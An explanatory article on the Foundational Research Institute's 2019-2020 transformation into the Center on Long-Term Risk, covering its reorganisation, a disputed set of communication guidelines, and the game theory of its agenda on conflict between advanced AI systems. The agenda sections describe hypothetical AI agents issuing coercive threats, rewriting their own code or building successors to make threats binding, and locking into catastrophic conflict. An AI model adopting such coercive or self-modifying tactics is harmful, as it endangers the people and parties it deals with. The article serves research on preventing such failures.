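# How the Foundational Research Institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk, 2019 to 2020

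## What the group was, and why it changed its name

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research charity in London. Its staff study how to prevent suffering risks (s-risks), which are futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. Until 6 March 2020 it was called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), and it was the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

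FRI goes back to July 2013. Brian Tomasik, who wrote essays on reducing suffering and worked at Microsoft, opened a Facebook poll on 11 July to name a new organisation for research on future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Volunteers did all the work in 2013, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists total costs of $28,422 for 2014. Two Swiss organisations, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, ran FRI's activities in 2015. EAF succeeded them, and FRI became one of its projects.

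Besides research, the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) plans for 2019 included grants to outside researchers, fundraising for other charities, tax-deductible giving for German, Swiss and Dutch donors, and a ballot initiative to put part of Zurich's city budget into effective development charities. EAF also supported local effective altruism groups in the German-speaking countries. In 2018 it was still a general effective altruism organisation with a research project attached. Over the next two years, the research project became most of the organisation.

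### S-risks and suffering-focused ethics

FRI's older definition of an s-risk covered any event that would cause suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Read strictly, that definition is very broad. In the discussion under the preface to the group's research agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk posted in December 2019, one reader gave the example of an intergalactic civilisation that spends 0.01% of its resources on programs that suffer, such as nature simulations or extremely realistic video games. This would be an s-risk even if nearly everyone there were very happy, because the civilisation is so large.

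Jesse Clifton, who wrote the agenda, told readers that EAF was reconsidering the definition, and the group later edited the preface to match a new one. An s-risk is now a risk of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability, and includes only suffering that somebody could still influence. The absolute amount of suffering is no longer enough to make something an s-risk, so the 0.01% civilisation counts only if its suffering is large relative to expected future suffering.

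Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering. The strongest version is that nothing else matters morally; a milder one is that relieving misery is more urgent than making happy people happier. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, identified two assumptions that people with such views might reject, unlike other longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the long-term future): that the existence of many flourishing future generations has high value, and that future lives will on average go well.

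Most people in the field apparently reject the moral assumption but keep the empirical one. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive. The best case for working on s-risks then rests on "fairly strong normative assumptions" or on how few people work on them. This is a large concession from the managers of the field's main organisation. Someone who doesn't share those assumptions and thinks the neglect is deserved has little reason to follow the group's priorities.

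The group focused on AI partly because of the amount of suffering it could cause. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, objects to treating extinction and utopia as the only possible outcomes. Humanity could survive and still spread suffering through space, and a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could do the same after humanity had gone. The center's later introduction, *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, adds that digital minds could exist in enormous numbers and, on some theories of consciousness, might be able to suffer. The guide acknowledges that the possibility of digital suffering is philosophically controversial. Much of the argument still depends on it, because suffering is less likely to reach an astronomical scale without it.

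### Three routes, and why conflict came first

In the agenda's preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk named malevolence, accident and conflict as the ways an s-risk might come about. Malevolence is the simplest, and means that somebody with power wants others to suffer. An accident doesn't require ill will. Clifton's example was the "near miss", where developers try to give an AI human values and get them almost right, but the small error produces something very bad. In a conflict, the parties cause suffering as a by-product or use it as a weapon.

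The group put conflict first because it thought conflict was among the most important, tractable and neglected sources of s-risk. It worried most about strategic threats against altruistic values. A threat works by promising to do something the target hates. An altruist hates the suffering of others, so carrying out a threat against an altruist means creating suffering. The preface cites the Cold War to show that threats can endanger a civilisation, and adds that the stakes may rise with transformative AI (TAI), AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

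That is about all the argument the preface contains for the ranking, and most of it takes the form "we believe". The editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, gave a better argument in the comments. An AI that is merely indifferent to people has no particular reason to make them suffer rather than not exist at all, and few people would build a cruel AI on purpose, which leaves threats as the remaining concern. But the editor endorsed the focus only for those who think s-risks far outweigh extinction. In the editor's view, anyone who thinks s-risks are worse than extinction, but not by far, should work on the indifferent AI, which is both more likely and technically easier to address. Clifton's answer to this sort of worry was that he had tried to choose topics that are also valuable to people with no special concern for s-risks.

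The ranking also changed. Within a year CLR had made malevolence its second focus area, though it admitted it didn't yet know how the area compared with the rest of its work.

### From Berlin to London

The history of the reorganisation comes almost entirely from the group's own plans, reviews and announcements. These are good evidence for dates, who joined and left, and what the leaders were trying to do, but weak evidence for whether the changes worked, because the people who made them also assessed them.

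At the end of 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote that it had changed strategy too slowly and had not put enough effort into consolidating its internal research and publishing an agenda. It was handing its community building to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a support network called LEAN, and local groups. The announcement of March 2020 dates this handover to 2018, but it was still under way at the end of that year. The foundation planned a research workshop and an agenda for 2019, and it had made Stefan Torges co-executive director alongside Jonas Vollmer.

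The group planned one workshop but held three in 2019. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* describes two days in Berlin in March with junior researchers, two and a half days in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, and three days near London in November with a more mixed group. The May workshop, the most ambitious, brought together 21 people working on AI safety and strategy at places that included DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and judged the event about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. People tend to rate events they chose to attend generously, so the multiple deserves little weight. The attendance list is more significant, because the group admitted that before 2018 researchers focused on extinction had hardly collaborated with those focused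 on s-risks.

Torges also wrote a report in 2019 on what makes research teams productive. The report led the group to conclude that it needed research leadership and that its researchers needed to sit closer together. Late that year it moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London, with a team of six. It said London would make it easier to attract and keep staff, and to work with researchers there and in Oxford. Some people in its network disliked the decision and thought the leaders had made it carelessly. The group blamed its own communication for that impression.

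The agenda, "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence", came out in December 2019. It was posted on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong as the *EAF Research agenda*, under the Effective Altruism Foundation's name rather than FRI's. The group stopped using both names three months later.

Several of the mistakes that the Center on Long-Term Risk admitted for 2019 concern the transition. It had not foreseen how much a turn towards s-risk research would change everyone's daily work. It had reorganised so often that it had no dependable routine for annual planning. It made two job offers for analyst posts; one candidate declined and the other appointment failed within months. It also fell short of its goals for written research, although it was satisfied with its internal drafts, nine of which it had circulated to workshop participants. This last mistake matters most because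 the group now justified itself by its research. Outsiders had no way to check its claims about the drafts.

In the same plans, the group wrote that it "currently lacks a lead researcher with academic experience and management skills". It had just hired Clifton part-time while he worked on a doctorate in statistics at North Carolina State University. But in the March 2020 announcement, the group calls him the "new Research Director" and lists his hiring among the changes of the past year. He may have taken on the role in the months between, or he may have received the title before he was doing the job. Either way, the announcement makes the leadership gap look more fully closed than the plans did a few months earlier. Clifton later became executive director and stepped down from that post in January 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*.

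### The communication guidelines

In March 2019, Vollmer and colleagues in EAF's management also wrote rules for how people in their circle should talk about the future. They worried about readers who combine three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should maximise what one personally values even against common sense and everyone else's wishes, and that one should act on one's ideas literally. Such a person might decide that causing human extinction would be good. EAF already argued against the second belief, and it didn't want to attack the third because taking ideas seriously is central to effective altruism. But it could promote pessimism about the future less.

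Vollmer and colleagues asked writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks without dwelling on how bad the future could be overall. Those who still wanted to discuss the fundamental questions were asked to go "beyond academic norms" and present some of the best arguments against their own position. Writers were also asked to add context to vivid descriptions of suffering, and could circulate riskier texts privately. The request covered blogs, talks, books and scholarly papers. Vollmer and colleagues added, "We do not ask you to lie or distort your views," and said honesty should take priority where it conflicted with cooperation.

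Beckstead wrote a companion document for longtermists. It asked them to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain tragedy, to flag assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, and to mention ways of reducing astronomical harms where they felt comfortable and the audience was receptive. Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, and several others endorsed it. Neither document was public, and people had to ask before sharing either one.

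In July 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a $1 million grant to EAF, with Beckstead as one of the two investigators. It wrote on its grant page that it had "felt ambivalent" about EAF's work and that speculative work on suffering could be counterproductive without careful communication. It also wrote that a major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share.

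Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher who was by then a doctoral student in philosophy, saw both sets of guidelines that month and objected. Knutsson (2019) thought the arrangement suppressed ideas behind the scenes, because EAF was encouraging even university employees to keep quiet about a respectable philosophical position and suggesting they cite Beckstead's dissertation and works by Beckstead's colleagues. Knutsson had a paper in press on the argument that certain moral views imply one should destroy the world, and Torges asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson also reported that someone had told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. FRI took him off its website at his suggestion.

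The grant was almost certainly connected to the guidelines, though it is unproven that they were a formal condition. In its plans for 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. Knutsson also gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines. In November 2019 he asked both organisations whether the grant was payment for them. Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its grant page. According to Knutsson (2019), Torges replied for EAF that he couldn't share more, and then that EAF was not interested in engaging.

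The charge of one-sidedness also has some merit. In their documents, EAF and Beckstead both asked for fairness to the other camp and put truth above cooperation, but EAF asked more of its own side than Beckstead asked of the other. EAF asked its side to steer away from one of its central questions and to consider citing particular opponents in print. Beckstead mainly asked the other side to acknowledge possibilities and read some of the s-risk literature. But EAF had a reason for its requests that didn't depend on any bargain, because an act of violence in the name of reducing suffering would have been a catastrophe by its own standards too. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that many of their recommendations would be worth following even if nobody reciprocated.

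The Center on Long-Term Risk replied that it had not sought feedback systematically enough, that some people were dissatisfied as a result, and that it should have published the full text sooner. It kept the policy because it still expected both sets of guidelines to make discussion of the long-term future more balanced. Both texts have since become public. The group had promised to reassess the collaboration at the end of 2020, but when the time came it put off its review of the guidelines by a few months.

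### The new name

The announcement of 6 March 2020 gives separate reasons for dropping each of the old names. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) wrote that "Foundational Research Institute" was "confusing and grandiose" for what the group did, and that other people had told it so. "Institute" is a protected term in the UK, where the group was now based, and seemed too grand for so few researchers. The word also suggested a body that mainly produces academic papers, whereas the group made grants, held workshops and gave career advice.

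The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had chosen its name, in German *Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus*, to help it coordinate the effective altruism movement in German-speaking countries, but it no longer did that work. In Britain, the name was also easy to confuse with that of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The group wanted a name that was descriptive, short, respectable to academics, and flexible enough to survive another change of plan. It brainstormed more than 600 ideas with community members, and the chosen name came from a session of the core team. The name leaves out "suffering", the word that sets the group apart, because the group had found that academics and other people outside effective altruism tend to associate it with direct charity or with activism on present-day causes. The group put the word in its tagline and mission statement instead, and used "risk" in the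 name to hint at its focus. It explained the choice in terms of these audiences, not the worries behind the communication guidelines. As a result, a stranger can't tell from the name what kind of long-term risk the group has in mind.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly liked the new name. In the thread under the Center on Long-Term Risk's announcement, they discussed whether to pronounce the initials as "clear" and why the name used "on" rather than "for". The group had run surveys and found that few people wanted the "clear" pronunciation. One reader pointed out that "for" might suggest the center was in favour of long-term risk.

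The announcement exists in two nearly identical versions that differ mainly in their openings. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) says that EAF, the parent organization, has renamed "our research project", which will now carry out most of EAF's activities. The version on CLR's site says that the group has renamed FRI and "will stop using the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) brand". Both accounts are accurate, and both versions add that EAF will remain the name of the legal entities, to save effort.

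Very little changed legally in March 2020, and CLR remained a project of EAF for almost two more years. The Charity Commission's *Governing document CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* gives 7 July 2021 as the registration date of a separate UK charity, and the group moved its operations into that charity at the end of the year. EAF closed in 2025. CLR's copy of the plans for 2020 uses "CLR" and "CLR Fund" in an account of 2019, when neither name existed.

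### The rest of 2020

Vollmer left in June, three months after the announcement, and at the end of the year the group was still trying out a new director. An earlier edition of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists Vollmer as a trustee of the new charity. The chief operating officer, Alfredo Parra, and a part-time operations analyst also left. Torges and a new part-time colleague took over their duties, but the group admitted that this was not enough to replace them.

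In its review of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported six research hires: four full-time researchers, a research engineer and a part-time assistant. EAF had budgeted for 12 full-time equivalents in 2019, and the plan for 2020 was 7.4. The team had about 10 by the end of 2020, with 13.7 planned for 2021. Total staffing was roughly back to its level before the reorganisation, but far more of the staff were doing research.

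Much of the growth came through a summer research fellowship, which the group first ran in 2020. It drew 67 applications and led to 11 offers. Everyone accepted, though two fellows postponed their three months until 2021. The fellowship led directly to at least four hires and two grants, which CLR took as a good sign. This shows that the fellowship worked as a way of finding staff, but it can't show how good the fellows' research was, because CLR chose both the fellows and the hires.

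CLR stopped its workshops because of the pandemic and held none in 2020. It decided against virtual ones because it lacked the capacity and thought they would be less valuable. Instead, it gave talks at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and several research centres.

CLR assessed its work in 2020 by asking its own team a set of "deliberately vague performance questions" and writing up the answers. It concluded that it had mostly built capacity and advanced its internal research that year, with public research to follow in 2021. It also said it wanted outside experts to assess its work in future, and was considering surveys, interviews and close reviews of particular papers.

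## Why advanced AI systems might fail to cooperate: the theory in the 2019 agenda

EAF posted the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in December 2019. CLR's site also has a version, Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It is dated January 2020 but lists Clifton's affiliation as the Center on Long-Term Risk, so somebody must have relabelled it after the name change.

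The agenda has seven sections, made up largely of open questions. After an introduction, Clifton covers strategy and governance, credibility, peaceful bargaining, and present-day machine learning. The sixth section, on "humans in the loop", covers AI systems that people still direct or supervise, and how people's actual bargaining habits would affect those systems. The seventh covers the foundations of rational agency, including decision-making that accounts for non-causal dependencies. For example, an agent might cooperate with a near-copy of itself because the copy will probably make the same choice, even though neither can influence the other.

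A cooperation failure is a costly outcome, such as a war or a threat carried out, when an agreement could have left every party better off. Clifton's central claim is that transformative AI could affect cooperation by changing how well agents make credible commitments (promises or threats that others have reason to believe), modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. For example, an AI might be able to make an agreement unbreakable by rewriting its own code, which a government can't do. Clifton adds that the losses may grow enormously as the parties become more capable. People using powerful but narrow AI tools could fail to cooperate in the same ways as independent AI agents.

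### Social dilemmas

The simplest models in the agenda are social dilemmas, games in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates but individual players may have reason not to. Clifton uses three classic examples, each with two players who choose independently whether to cooperate or defect.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 each | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −2 each |
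| Chicken | 0 each | −1 for the cooperator, 1 for the defector | −10 each |
| Stag Hunt | 3 each | 0 for the cooperator, 2 for the defector | 1 each |

In the formal definition of a social dilemma, R is each player's payoff when both cooperate, and P is each player's payoff when both defect. When only one cooperates, S is the cooperator's payoff and T is the defector's. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and the players have a reason to defect out of greed or fear. Greed means that T is greater than R, so a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. Fear means that P is greater than S, so a player who expects the other to defect should defect too.

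Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have both reasons to defect. Each scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2 when they could have had −1. Political scientists have modelled arms races as Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both countries would be better off disarmed but neither wants to disarm while the other builds up. In the Stag Hunt, fear is the only reason to defect, so each player does what they expect the other to do.

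Chicken involves only greed. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one yields, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither yields, they crash and each gets −10. These payoffs narrowly fail the definition of a social dilemma, because 2R and T + S are both zero, but this doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in which one driver stands firm and the other yields, but the rules don't determine which driver does which. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If the other driver stands firm with probability *q*, a driver who yields gets −*q* on average, while one who stands firm gets (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. A driver will randomise only if the two options are equally good,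 which happens when *q* is 0.1. Each driver therefore stands firm 10% of the time, and 1% of encounters end in a crash.

Both drivers know exactly how bad a crash would be, and neither makes a mistake. Yet they average −0.1 each, when they could have had 0 if both always yielded. The crash rate depends on the payoffs. If a crash had a payoff of −100 for each driver and the other payoffs stayed the same, each would stand firm only 1% of the time, and one encounter in 10,000 would end in a crash. The average loss would fall to 0.01. If all the original payoffs were instead multiplied by 100, crashes would still happen 1% of the time and do a hundred times the damage. In this equilibrium, then, greater destructive power increases expected losses only if the prizes grow too.

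### Why rational parties might fight

Unlike drivers in Chicken, countries in a dispute can negotiate, which makes war harder to explain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders who know that war is costly don't agree on a settlement beforehand.

Take a territory worth 100 to each of two countries. The stronger country has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 20. War is then worth 40 to the stronger country (60 − 20) and 20 to the weaker one (40 − 20). Any division that gives the stronger country more than 40 and less than 80 is better for both than fighting.

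Fearon identified three reasons why rational leaders might miss such a bargain:

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them. If both countries in the example thought they had a 75% chance of winning, each would expect 55 from war, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. They can't simply compare notes, because a weak country can get better terms by passing for a strong one.
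- **No credible commitment.** A settlement may exist that both prefer to war, but one side would later have a reason to break it.
- **Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes can't be shared, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy.

Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of the three explanations for war, since states can usually offer side payments or take turns. Clifton sets them aside with an example of simulated conflict, based on an argument in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In the example, the territory can't be divided, but both countries trust a war simulator. They run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. The stronger country still wins 60% of the time, but neither country suffers the losses of a war, so the arrangement is worth 60 to the stronger country and 40 to the weaker one, compared with 40 and 20 for fighting.

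The example assumes that the countries agree on the odds, so neither can be successfully hiding its strength. It also assumes that the loser will honour the result, but a country that has just lost the simulation gets nothing, while it could still expect 40 or 20 from a real war. Powell argued that the lottery shows a better outcome than war exists even when the stakes are indivisible, and that the obstacle is the countries' inability to commit to it. Powell therefore counted two explanations of war, "not three", and treated indivisibility as a commitment problem. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), later made the same point about two countries drawing lots for a holy site.

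### A reader's objection

Clifton ranked commitment above divisibility, arguing that parties who can commit and share information honestly can often manage without divisible stakes. A reader of the Alignment Forum version questioned this ranking. The reader thought one could just as well argue that parties who share information honestly and can divide the stakes don't need to commit, because neither has a reason to break a fixed division that is better for both than war.

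Clifton first replied that a party might still attack after losing a coin toss, but this didn't address the reader's point, which was about settlements without a coin toss. Clifton then acknowledged that the text had been unclear and gave a better example. A state that expects to become weaker relative to a rival may attack while it still has good odds. The rival would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it can't make the promise binding. War can therefore break out even when both sides know everything relevant and can divide the stakes however they like.

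In Powell's model, the declining state fights only if the shift in power is large enough. Suppose two patient states bargain repeatedly over a territory, and war would destroy 20% of its value. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning now and will soon have a 70% chance. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60% of what the war leaves, or 48% of the original value. If it waits, the rising state will be able to insist on 56%, leaving at most 44%, so the declining state does better by fighting. If the rising state's chance would rise only to 60%, waiting would leave the declining state up to 52%, and it would not fight.

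This answers the objection. It also gives more reason to worry about AI than the simulation example does, because a sudden technical lead could shift power quickly. In the strategy section, Clifton asks whether AI capabilities will jump or improve gradually, mainly because jumps might leave one actor dominant. In Powell's model, the speed of change can also determine whether there is a war before one actor becomes dominant.

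Powell also drew on history to argue that private information does not explain every war. After several years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve, yet many of these wars continue. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, but became more willing to fight as it learned them. If these readings are right, AI systems that could reveal everything about themselves would remove one cause of war but could still fight because of another.

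### Threats and commitment races

Carrying out a threat after the target has refused usually leaves the threatener worse off. Game theorists account for this with a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium called a subgame perfect equilibrium. The players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium both in the whole game and in whatever remains of it after each possible move. This rules out threats that the threatener would have no reason to carry out when the time came.

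In one of Clifton's examples, a target that gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Once the target has refused, the threatener does better by backing down, which loses it nothing. A one-off threat between rational agents is therefore not credible, and the target can refuse because it knows the threatener will back down.

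There are several ways around this result. Agents that meet repeatedly can build a reputation for keeping their word. People also punish others at their own expense. In the Ultimatum Game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair splits. Clifton suggests that AI systems might pick up similar habits if they learn in environments with many other agents.

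The threatener can also use a commitment device, which removes the option of backing down or penalizes it. The target must then choose between losing 5 and losing 10, so it gives in. An AI might do this by changing its own code or building a successor that is certain to carry out the threat, as long as it can prove to the target that it has done so. Proving it may be hard because, as Clifton points out, AI systems lack some of the signals that evolution gave people, such as visible anger.

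Targets can commit as well. If the target has already made itself unable to give in, and the threatener knows this, the threatener has nothing to gain from a threat and can lose 2. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other. Kokotajlo (2019) described the possible consequences in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. In Chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

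Kokotajlo was writing about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how the present situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and it will usually give in to credible threats itself. The outcome depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on the time at which it commits. An agent that learns of another's commitment will adapt to it, so it may prefer to commit before it has learned much. The pressure to commit is therefore strongest when the agent knows least about which commitments to make.

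In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems separately resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different standard formulas for a fair bargain, and each considers it bullying to demand more than its own formula allows. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. Neither wanted war, and each may have thought its commitment was purely defensive.

To the objection that a highly intelligent AI would see the danger and choose a better commitment, Kokotajlo replied that it might commit before it was wise enough to do so. Another objection was that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could make devastating commitments just by altering its code, and that it might be harder to retaliate against. But the post has no formal model of the race, and Kokotajlo described its claims as "weakly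 held". Kokotajlo later became more confident, and added in September 2020 that this was one of the most important things to be thinking about.

It isn't clear whether making AI systems more transparent would help them cooperate. Clifton notes that a country under close surveillance would struggle to build a doomsday device in secret, which makes simultaneous commitments less likely. But transparency could also encourage commitments, because a driver in a game of chicken gains little by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk still held that credible commitments could either help AI systems cooperate or let them lock in incompatible demands.

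### How likely is conflict?

These models show that rational agents can end up in conflicts they would all prefer to avoid, sometimes even when they know all the facts. Intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation. The models can't show how often such conflicts would happen, because that depends on the goals, beliefs and abilities of the systems involved. The 1% crash rate in Chicken, for example, follows from payoffs that Clifton chose for illustration.

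CLR hasn't closed this gap with other evidence. In a March 2021 overview of its work on multi-agent systems, Clifton wrote that catastrophic conflict between AI systems was more likely than many longtermists thought. He acknowledged that "some very smart people disagree" and then simply assumed that the chance of such conflict was high enough to matter.

Advanced AI might be much better than people at solving these problems. Two systems could exchange copies of themselves for inspection, or build a joint successor whose goal was to uphold a treaty. Clifton gave three reasons in 2022 why this might not be enough. An AI that spends time designing a more transparent successor could fall behind its rivals. The ability to start a destructive conflict might arrive before the ability to prevent one. And some systems might be too complex for anyone to verify what they would fight for. The first two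 reasons apply mainly to the early years of advanced AI, so they give less reason to expect conflict in the distant future. Clifton added that even perfect credibility wouldn't prevent incompatible commitments, since agents must sometimes commit without knowing what others have committed to.

Clifton also acknowledged in the agenda that AI systems may not behave like the rational agents in the models, and warned that the research could backfire. A better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective, and some critics think that naive use of idealised models in Cold War strategy did harm. Clifton therefore included the dangers of the research among the questions to study.

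## The proposed remedies and the first attempts to test them

In the agenda, Clifton looks for ways of settling disputes that rational agents would prefer to destructive conflict. He isn't confident that AI systems will use them by default. People may dictate how their systems bargain, and some remedies may depend on early design choices, such as how transparent developers make their systems to one another.

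### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which players submit computer programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's source code. Clifton reproduces Tennenholtz's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and each get a payoff of −1. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets −2 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so the two copies form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs.

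The solution is fragile because the program compares text rather than behaviour. If two developers write it independently and one picks a different variable name, their programs defect against each other. The developers have to agree on the exact code beforehand, and if they can do that, they have already solved much of their coordination problem.

Clifton adds that an agent may not do what its code specifies. If two robots play a game by pressing buttons, each can read the other's program and still not know whether the other will press the button its program selects. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact without revealing anything else, might help solve this problem.

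### Commitments to an agreed split

Two agents who want the same prize might each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up all of it. If both commit, both must carry out their threats, as when neither driver swerves in a game of Chicken. Clifton proposes that each agent instead commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. The split should give each agent more than it could expect from the original contest. Many splits usually meet this condition, so the agents also need a rule for choosing one.

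Game theorists have several such rules, called bargaining solutions, which give different answers. Suppose each unit of a resource is worth twice as much to Bob's agent as to Alice's, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains and gives each agent half of the resource. The egalitarian solution makes the gains equal, which gives Alice's agent two-thirds. A utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the gains and gives everything to Bob's agent. If Alice's agent commits to the egalitarian split and Bob's to the Nash split, Alice's agent demands two-thirds and Bob's demands half. These demands add up to more than the whole resource, so both agents carry out their threats.

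Clifton calls the mechanism "brittle" for this reason, and it would also fail if estimates of the payoffs differed slightly. He suggests committing to a longer procedure, such as alternating offers. Another idea is for each agent to promise to back down if the other has made an incompatible commitment. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk explained that an agent might refuse to make this promise because the other agent could exploit it by demanding more.

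Private information makes a settlement even harder to reach. Clifton cites a result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that a settlement nobody would reject exists only if war is costly enough, because the settlement has to satisfy each side even when that side is as strong as it might be. If two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and each might be strong enough to expect a 75% chance of winning, the settlement must offer each of them at least 75 minus its cost of war. The two offers can fit within 100 only if war costs each country at least 25.

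### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts so that anyone threatening the agent will target that goal instead of what the agent really values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work for the group in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that decides for him, and he instructs it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as he would about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she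 burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Clifton's version makes the surrogate goal slightly easier to threaten, so that the threatener has a reason to choose it. In his example, the target acts through a representative that has that goal.

| Threatener's choice | Representative gives in | Representative refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten the true goal | Target −5, threatener 5 | Target −10, threatener −2 |
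| Threaten the surrogate goal | Target −5, threatener 5 | Target 0, threatener −1.9 |
| Make no threat | 0 each | 0 each |

The representative counts a carried-out surrogate threat as −10, the same as a real one. If it refuses 20% of the time, a threatener who threatens the true goal gains 3.6 on average (80% of 5, minus 20% of 2), and the target loses 6. At the same refusal rate, a threatener who threatens the surrogate gains 3.62, and the target loses 4. Both do better with the surrogate, although the target still loses whenever its representative gives in.

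This works only if the representative is about as likely to give in to surrogate threats as to real ones. In the example, if it refuses surrogate threats 21% of the time and real ones 20%, threatening the surrogate earns only 3.55, and the threatener goes back to threatening the true goal. If carrying out the surrogate threat harms the threatener less, the representative can refuse it more often, but no more than 28% of the time even if carrying it out does the threatener no harm.

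Threats are also more likely when the threatener loses less from them. A threat against the true goal is worth making if the representative refuses less than about 71% of the time. That limit rises to about 72% for the surrogate goal, and to 100% if the threatener loses nothing. An agent that has adopted one surrogate goal may have reason to adopt another to protect it, then a third, each more attractive to threaten than the last. If every step reduced the threatener's loss by another 0.1, the threatener would lose nothing by threatening the twentieth surrogate. Clifton warns that the target could give away much more than with a single surrogate.

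The threatener must also believe that the representative has the surrogate goal. Clifton expects that others won't easily be able to identify the goals of advanced AI systems, so these systems will have to signal them through their actions, possibly in ways that set back their real goals. A zero-knowledge proof might show that the representative has the surrogate goal without revealing how it will respond to a threat.

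### Learning agents that punish defection

The agenda also includes a scheme for agents that learn by trial and error. Their developers first agree on a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for both parties together. The simplest adds up the two payoffs, and others correspond to the bargaining solutions above. Each agent learns the behaviour that maximises the agreed score, and punishes the other if it appears to be doing something else. To detect this, an agent might check the other's actions directly, notice that its own rewards are lower than they should be, or train a model to estimate the probability that the other is cooperating.

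The harshest punishment for defecting is to minimise the other agent's payoff from then on, a strategy called grim trigger. If two agents using it can always tell whether the other has defected, neither has a reason to defect. But if a test for defection has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rounds, and a single one would start a permanent conflict. Clifton calls grim trigger "intuitively an extremely dangerous strategy" and suggests more forgiving punishments. The danger is especially awkward for a group that works on s-risks, because a powerful agent using grim trigger would deliberately make things as bad as it could for another.

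### What developers would have to agree on

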